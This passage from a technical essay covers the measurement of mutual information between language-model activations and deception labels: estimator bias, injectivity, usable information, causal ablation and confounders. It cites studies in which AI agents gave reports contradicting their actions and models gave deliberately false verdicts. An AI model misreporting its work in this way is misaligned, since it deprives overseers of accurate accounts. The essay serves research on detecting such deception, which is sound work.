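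The most striking disagreement in Tai's results is 0.95 for MINE against 0.10 for KSG, but these numbers are not amounts of mutual information. Tai derives an upper limit on the sum of two quantities: the information shared by the model's code and the reference solution, and the information shared by the code written for the original prompt and for the altered one. The ratio is the share of that limit which the estimated sum reaches. For one set of 50 problems, the figures were:

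| | MINE | KSG |
|---|---|---|
| Model's code and reference solution (nats) | 3.72 | 0.14 |
| Code for original and altered prompts (nats) | 22.71 | 2.65 |
| Share of the limit | 0.95 | 0.10 |

With 50 examples, KSG's maximum estimate is 2.65 nats, which is exactly the value in the second row. Both ratios imply a limit of about 28 nats. Even with both KSG estimates at their maximum, the ratio would have been only 0.19, so KSG could not have confirmed a ratio near 1. Tai is right not to rely on the MINE result without support from a second estimator, but the low KSG ratio isn't evidence that the true ratio is low.

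The data processing inequality is easy to misapply to Tai's filters. It implies that stripping comments from both prompts cannot increase the mutual information between the prompts, but it doesn't limit the mutual information between their activations, because the activations for a filtered prompt are not a function of the activations for the original prompt. Removing comments can make two prompts more alike, and their activations can then share more information. For one model, CodeLlama, the highest MINE estimate rose from 12.35 to 18.33 nats after this step. Estimation error may explain part of the rise, but the mutual information between the activations could also have increased.

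### Rankings and absolute values

MINE and KSG agreed more closely on rankings than on absolute values, though not perfectly. Tai's results let us compare how the two estimators rank the filters, counting "no filter" as one. After subtracting the shuffled values, the rank correlation for the information shared by prompts is 0.80 across five filters for CodeLlama and 0.94 across six for a Qwen model. For the generated code, it is about 0.7 in both models. These sets are small, and the KSG values are close together below their maximum, so minor changes could reorder them.

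In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets*, the correlation between the nearest-neighbour and pattern estimates is 0.892 across all 75 networks. Part of this correlation comes from combining three datasets with very different label entropies, since any reasonable estimator would give higher values on the digits than on the cancer records. Within the 15 digit networks, the correlation is 0.76.

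The choice of $k$ mattered little in these studies. Changing it from 3 to 10 raised the correlation for the digit networks only from 0.759 to 0.772, and Garcin and colleagues found broadly the same measurements with different values of $k$ and different distance measures. An estimate that is stable when $k$ changes can still be wrong, because tied activations or thousands of coordinates distort the results for every small $k$.

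Agreement between training runs can be just as misleading. In the ReLU study, the pattern estimates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.148 bit when there were fewer than 0.05 distinct patterns per example, and 0.025 bit when there were more than 0.3. When almost every example has its own pattern, the method returns the full label entropy, as binning does with one point per bin, so the runs agree because their estimates are all at the maximum. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the number of patterns per example with every estimate.

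Shuffling labels before training tests something different from shuffling them before estimation. On the synthetic shapes, the researchers trained networks with three layers of 25 units on random labels, then measured information about the true ones. These networks classified only 15.9% of test points correctly, but their activation patterns held an estimated 2.43 bits about the true label, compared with 2.54 bits after normal training. The classes occupy separate areas of the plane, so almost any fine division of the plane carries information about them. Because this information is real, an ordinary permutation control would not have revealed that it doesn't come from learning the labels.

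Shuffled pairs revealed MINE's upward bias, and the data processing inequality revealed the underestimates for screen images. Tai's Gaussian test would have been more useful if it had matched the real measurement. It had 1,200 examples and at most 1.53 nats of true information, far below KSG's maximum of 5.83 nats for that sample size. On a test with 164 examples, eight coordinates on each side and 10 nats of true information, KSG could not have returned more than 3.84 nats, so the underestimate would have been obvious.

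With a yes-or-no safety label, the nearest-neighbour maximum is almost exactly the label entropy, so it doesn't cause this distortion. But a calibration still has to match the planned measurement in the number of examples, the number of projected coordinates and the base rate. Good results on a balanced label would be weak evidence that the estimator is accurate for a behaviour that occurs in 0.8% of cases.

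## What information in activations shows about a model

If a valid lower bound on the information that activations carry about a balanced deception label is 0.9 bit, the activations nearly determine the label. This does not establish that the model represents its own behaviour as deceptive, because much weaker explanations also fit the bound.

### Information already in the text

A language model's activations are a function of the text it has read, so they cannot hold more information about a label than the text does. If different texts always give different activation vectors, the activations cannot hold less either, because each vector then identifies its text. Writing $S$ for the text,

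$$I(T;Y) = I(S;Y).$$

A map that never sends two inputs to the same output is called injective. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that almost all decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for language models, are injective in this sense. The proof has four steps:

1. For any two texts, the squared distance between their last-token vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, which means that a power series describes it around every point.
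2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random parameters have no chance of landing on it.
3. It is not zero everywhere, because some choice of parameters separates the two texts. For example, one attention head can look at the first token where they differ.
4. Gradient descent cannot squeeze the random starting parameters onto the thin set, so training preserves the property with probability one.

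Step 3 needs only one attention head, so the argument should also apply to a network cut off after any block. In theory, therefore, the last token's information about a label can rise only at the first block, where the vector starts to depend on more than one token, and stays constant after that.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions. ReLU units are not smooth, and the small ReLU networks with a whole layer switched off gave identical activations for different inputs, which is called a collision. Real language models also round their numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions directly. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no identical last-token vectors in any model or layer they tested. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. *Transformer Injectivity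 & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

If the text determines the label, every layer after the first block therefore contains all of $H(Y)$, even in an untrained network, since the theorem covers random parameters. Suppose each prompt contains a 40-digit number and the label is whether that number is prime. The untrained network's activations contain full information about the label because they identify the number, although the network has computed nothing about primes. The same applies to whether a statement is false, or to the verdict of a consistent annotator who reads only the transcript. The information is less than $H(Y)$ when the text does not determine the label, such as whether a reply that the model has yet to sample will be deceptive.

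A model's activations can reveal another model's deception. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and recorded when the agents' reports contradicted their actions. They then ran transcripts from Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a linear probe on its activations. The probe ranked a transcript with a false claim above one without in 97.9% of pairs. GLM had not produced the false claims itself, so the signal came from its processing of the transcripts. The test had only 37 positive examples, and at a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe detected just 18.9% of them.

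To learn what training added, an analyst needs to compare the trained model with something simpler, such as an untrained copy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. It argues that comparing with random guessing doesn't separate what the model computed from what the input already contained.

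Another option is a classifier that uses surface features of the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calls this classifier's score the floor and applies it to published probes. For probes of truth and user attributes, the surface features were short sequences of characters or words. For Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, the floor used which player had placed each disc and ignored later flips.

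| What the probe predicts | Floor (accuracy) | Probe (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| A user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Othello board, discs labelled black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello board, discs labelled "mine" or "theirs" | 0.81 | 0.99 |

The user-attribute probes scored high but barely exceeded the floor, because the role-played users wrote clues about themselves into the conversation. The truth probe scored similarly, and surface features explained none of its score. But within the number-comparison datasets, the floor was 0.97 to 0.99, so a truth probe trained and tested there would have shown little about the model.

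### The debate over strong and weak probes

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that a representation encodes a property, or only that the probe has learned the task. They proposed choosing probes that do well on the real task and badly on a control task that gives each word a random label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects the distinction. It argues that if the aim is to measure mutual information, a probe that learns the task better gives a tighter lower bound, so there is no reason to restrict the probe. But it also concludes that if every embedding is unique, the embeddings hold exactly as much information as the sentence. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about language and give the same answer for every such model. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that embeddings are unique in decoder-only models.

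Its experiments show that real probes fall short of that ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's true information about parts of speech cannot be lower than fastText's, but the estimate for BERT was higher than the one for fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish it was 0.13 bit lower, because the BERT probe was further from perfect than the fastText probe.

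Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that information theory does support the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted the conclusion about mutual information but argued that probing should measure something other than mutual information. They noted that a code giving every sentence its own integer has as much mutual information with any property as BERT does, yet nobody would find it as useful.

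The strongest probe gives the best lower bound on the total information activations contain about a label. But if the text determines the label, that total is the same in every layer and in an untrained network, so a perfect estimator would give the same value for all of them. Differences in the estimates between layers can then only reflect how easy the information is to extract, or estimation error.

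### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure for this. Choose a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed readers, such as all linear classifiers. Each reader $f$ takes the activations and returns a probability for each label. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any reader in the family can reach,

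$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(y \mid t)\big],$$

and the usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid T).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest loss that a reader in the family $\mathcal V$ can reach while ignoring the activations. It equals $H(Y)$ if some reader in the family can output the base rate. When $\mathcal V$ contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information.

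Processing can increase usable information. The data processing inequality holds for mutual information because anyone who has $T$ could compute $Z$ and use it, but a restricted reader may be unable to do that computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which reveal as much as the plain text to someone with unlimited computing power. For any realistic reader, decrypting them creates usable information.

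The same effect occurs when the label is the product $ab$ of two signs. A linear classifier given $a$ and $b$ can do no better than guessing, so the usable information is zero. If an earlier layer has multiplied them, the same classifier gets the full 1 bit. Much of a network's processing is like this, so usable information can grow from layer to layer while total information stays constant.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tried to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its final answer to a harmful request would be safe. On one benchmark, a linear probe on the activations reached an F1 score of 69.1, while classifiers and a language model that read the same reasoning as text scored between 43.6 and 52.1. For a fixed model, the activations are a function of the prompt and the reasoning, so they contained no information beyond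 what was in those two, but they held it in a form that a simple classifier could use. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that form, because the prediction methods differed as well as their inputs.

### Where a linear projection belongs

The combination of CCA and a nearest-neighbour estimate is also a restricted reader. It may apply any function it likes, but only to a few linear combinations of the activations. Let $\mathcal V_k$ be the family of all such readers with $k$ combinations. For a fixed matrix $W$, the best reader outputs the true probability of the label given $WT$, and its loss is $H(Y \mid WT)$. Choosing the best matrix as well gives

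$$I_{\mathcal V_k}(T \to Y) = \max_W I(WT;Y),$$

which is the max-sliced mutual information of the activations and the label. CCA picks one matrix, so its true value is at most this large:

$$I(W_{\text{CCA}}T;Y) \;\le\; I_{\mathcal V_k}(T \to Y) \;\le\; I(T;Y).$$

The measured figure thus estimates a lower bound on the information this family of readers can use, and it can be far below the total information in the activations. The family is more expressive than linear classifiers because its readers can also use a difference in spread along a direction.

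The nearest-neighbour step adds another restriction because it can detect only patterns wider than the gaps between sample points. Suppose a network gives every sentence a random integer, as in the example of Hewitt and colleagues, and no sentence repeats in the sample. Neighbouring integers then have unrelated labels, so the Ross estimator gives zero on average, even though the integer identifies the sentence and can therefore contain all $H(Y)$ of the information about the label.

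This makes the low-dimensional estimate more useful for studying a model than a perfect estimate of total information. An untrained network and a trained one can have the same total information but very different low-dimensional estimates. A high estimate also means that a monitor that computes one projection and looks up a probability would work on similar data.

### Readable information that the model does not use

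Mutual information does not depend on how later layers use the activations, so a label can be perfectly readable and still have no effect on the model's output.

Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this for a linear truth probe on Gemma-2-9B in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the model to give incorrect verdicts on factual statements and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly a small change in each feature shifts the model's preference between "True" and "False".

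The two rankings had only 12 of their top 100 features in common, though chance would give fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features from the activations and counted how many answers flipped:

- Features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers when they removed 16 features, and 27% when they removed 54.
- Features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%.
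- Random features flipped 1%.

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so removing the features had not simply broken it. Features in the first group were chosen partly for their effect on the output, so their larger effect is unsurprising. It is more informative that features in the second group changed the probe's reading about five times as much as the first group did, but affected the answers less. The gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other.

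Removing the shared features also did not restore correct answers or make the model honest. Across 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", so the features did affect which word the model chose.

The opposite mistake is to remove a signal, see no change in the model's behaviour and conclude that the model does not use the signal. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example with two activations, $(y, y)$, both equal to the label $y$. The probe uses only the first, so deleting it disables the probe but leaves the label in the second. If the model uses the second, its behaviour will not change, even though that behaviour depends entirely on the label.

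Jiang tested this on small models that tracked properties such as bracket depth or whether a string had an odd number of ones. After he deleted a probe's direction, a newly trained probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked. He then kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance or a fixed budget ran out. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their task accuracy relative to the original, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed less than 3%. One model had lost only 0.02% of its accuracy when he deleted a single direction.

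CCA finds one direction for a yes-or-no label, so deleting that direction is the weak test that Jiang criticises. Before interpreting the effect on behaviour, an analyst should fit a new projection to the altered activations and measure how much information it captures on held-out examples. Even a result near zero would show only that this type of projection captures little information. Nearly all of the total information should remain, because deleting a few hundred directions out of thousands will rarely give two texts identical activations.

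### Confounding

A confounder is a property, such as topic or length, that differs between deceptive and honest examples in the data without being part of deception. The activations reflect the whole text, so any such difference adds to the estimate.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found a confound in their own tests. They gave models a hint containing the answer and later asked the models whether they would have answered the same way without it. The probes did better when the transcript included the model's reasoning, but that reasoning mentioned the hint in 98–100% of deceptive cases and only 60–74% of honest ones. With equal numbers of both, knowing whether the reasoning mentioned the hint would by itself give between 0.10 and 0.24 bits of information about the label.

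*Position* (2026) tested published deception probes on honest text with the surface features of deception, such as sarcasm, a character with a medieval peasant's beliefs, and a translator translating someone else's deceptive line. The probes often had high false positive rates.

The label can also mark something other than what its name suggests. Researchers often train probes to tell deceptive instructions from honest ones. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), such probes did not consistently rank actual lying in a model's own responses during a game.

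If the analyst has recorded the confounder $C$, conditional mutual information can account for it. The formula is the same as for projection loss, with $C$ in place of $Z$. $I(T;Y \mid C)$ is the information the activations provide about the label beyond what $C$ already provides. When $C$ is discrete, this is the average mutual information within groups of examples that share a value of $C$, weighted by how common each value is. The lower-bound argument still holds, because a fixed projection cannot add information within any of these groups.

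Suppose half of all answers are deceptive, and 80% of the deceptive answers but only 20% of the honest ones are about finance. Let the activations contain the topic, the deception signal $t$ from the running example, or both. Within each class, $t$ does not depend on the topic. The values are in bits:

| What the activations contain | $I(T;Y)$ | $I(T;Y \mid C)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.278 | 0 |
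| Deception signal only | 0.486 | 0.336 |
| Both | 0.614 | 0.336 |

In the first row, the activations encode only the topic, but the ordinary estimate of their information about deception is 0.278 bit. Conditioning on the topic removes this amount. In the third row, the total consists of 0.278 bit from the topic and 0.336 bit that the activations add.

The second row shows a drawback of conditioning. The signal has 0.486 bit about deception, but only 0.336 bit remains after conditioning, because the topic already predicts part of the label. If the topics were balanced across both classes, the same signal would give its full 0.486 bit. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly designs its probe's training data to remove known confounders. The data include simple facts for which the instructions conflict with the true answer.

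Conditioning on confounders requires more data, because each group needs enough examples for a separate estimate. Ten yes-or-no confounders define 1,024 groups. With 8,000 examples spread evenly, each group has about eight, or four per class. An example's third-nearest neighbour in its class is then the farthest one, so the neighbourhood covers the whole class. If the classes are fully separated, the Ross estimator returns 0.76 nat, which exceeds the label's entropy of 0.69 nat. Real groups are uneven, and many would have too few examples for any estimate. For a continuous confounder such as length, the analyst has to use bins or an estimator that adds length as another dimension.

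Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, avoids splitting the data. It trains one probe on the confounder alone and another on the confounder together with the activations, then subtracts one score from the other. With cross-entropy as the loss, the reduction equals

$$I(T;Y \mid C) + (\text{excess loss of the first probe}) - (\text{excess loss of the second}),$$

where excess loss is how far each probe is from the best possible one. A poor first probe therefore makes the result too high. If $C$ has only a few values, the analyst can instead estimate $H(Y \mid C)$ from the label frequencies for each value and subtract the second probe's loss, which gives a lower bound again, apart from sampling error.

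Hewitt and colleagues used the method to compare the two upper layers of ELMo, an older language model. When they subtracted the score of the word embeddings, the first layer had 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech and the second had 0.16. When they conditioned on the embeddings instead, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Most of the information the second layer seemed to have lost was therefore already available from the word alone.

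None of these methods can remove a confounder that nobody has recorded. Setting $C$ to the full text does not work either, because the activations are then a function of $C$ and $I(T;Y \mid C)$ is zero for every model and label. The analyst has to decide which properties count as mere cues, and the result depends on that choice. Garg recommends stating the choice before looking at the probe scores.

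### High and low results

A high lower bound shows that a reader could recover the recorded label from the activations on data like the evaluation set, but not necessarily on other data. In the topic-only example, a probe that calls every finance answer deceptive is right 80% of the time. If the association reverses in deployment, so that 80% of honest answers are about finance, the same probe is right 20% of the time. The mutual information on the new data is still 0.278 bit, because a reader trained on that data would learn the opposite rule and again be right 80% of the time.

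A low result can have many causes besides missing information. The projection may have discarded the signal, noise may have hidden it, or the network may have stored it in a form that simple methods cannot use. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarising earlier work on probes, calls a negative result weak evidence that the information is absent. Nikolaou and colleagues go further and argue that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. Their claim holds for labels that the text determines, but a label that depends on an answer not yet sampled may be partly unpredictable from any activations.

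A lower probe score on new data is just as ambiguous. The representation may be worse, or the target may be harder to predict even from the full input. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed them for the total precision of those studies. On a new distribution, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best score achievable from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. As a share of the range between the floor and this ceiling, the probe's score rose from 78% to 82%.

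A low estimate can still count against a particular encoding if the same procedure recovers a planted label encoded that way. Suppose the procedure recovers nearly all of the 0.5 bit carried by a planted label that shifts the mean activation, but returns only 0.02 bit for deception with the same base rate and number of examples. Deception is then unlikely to shift the mean as strongly at that layer, though the model could still encode it as the product of the signs of two activation components.
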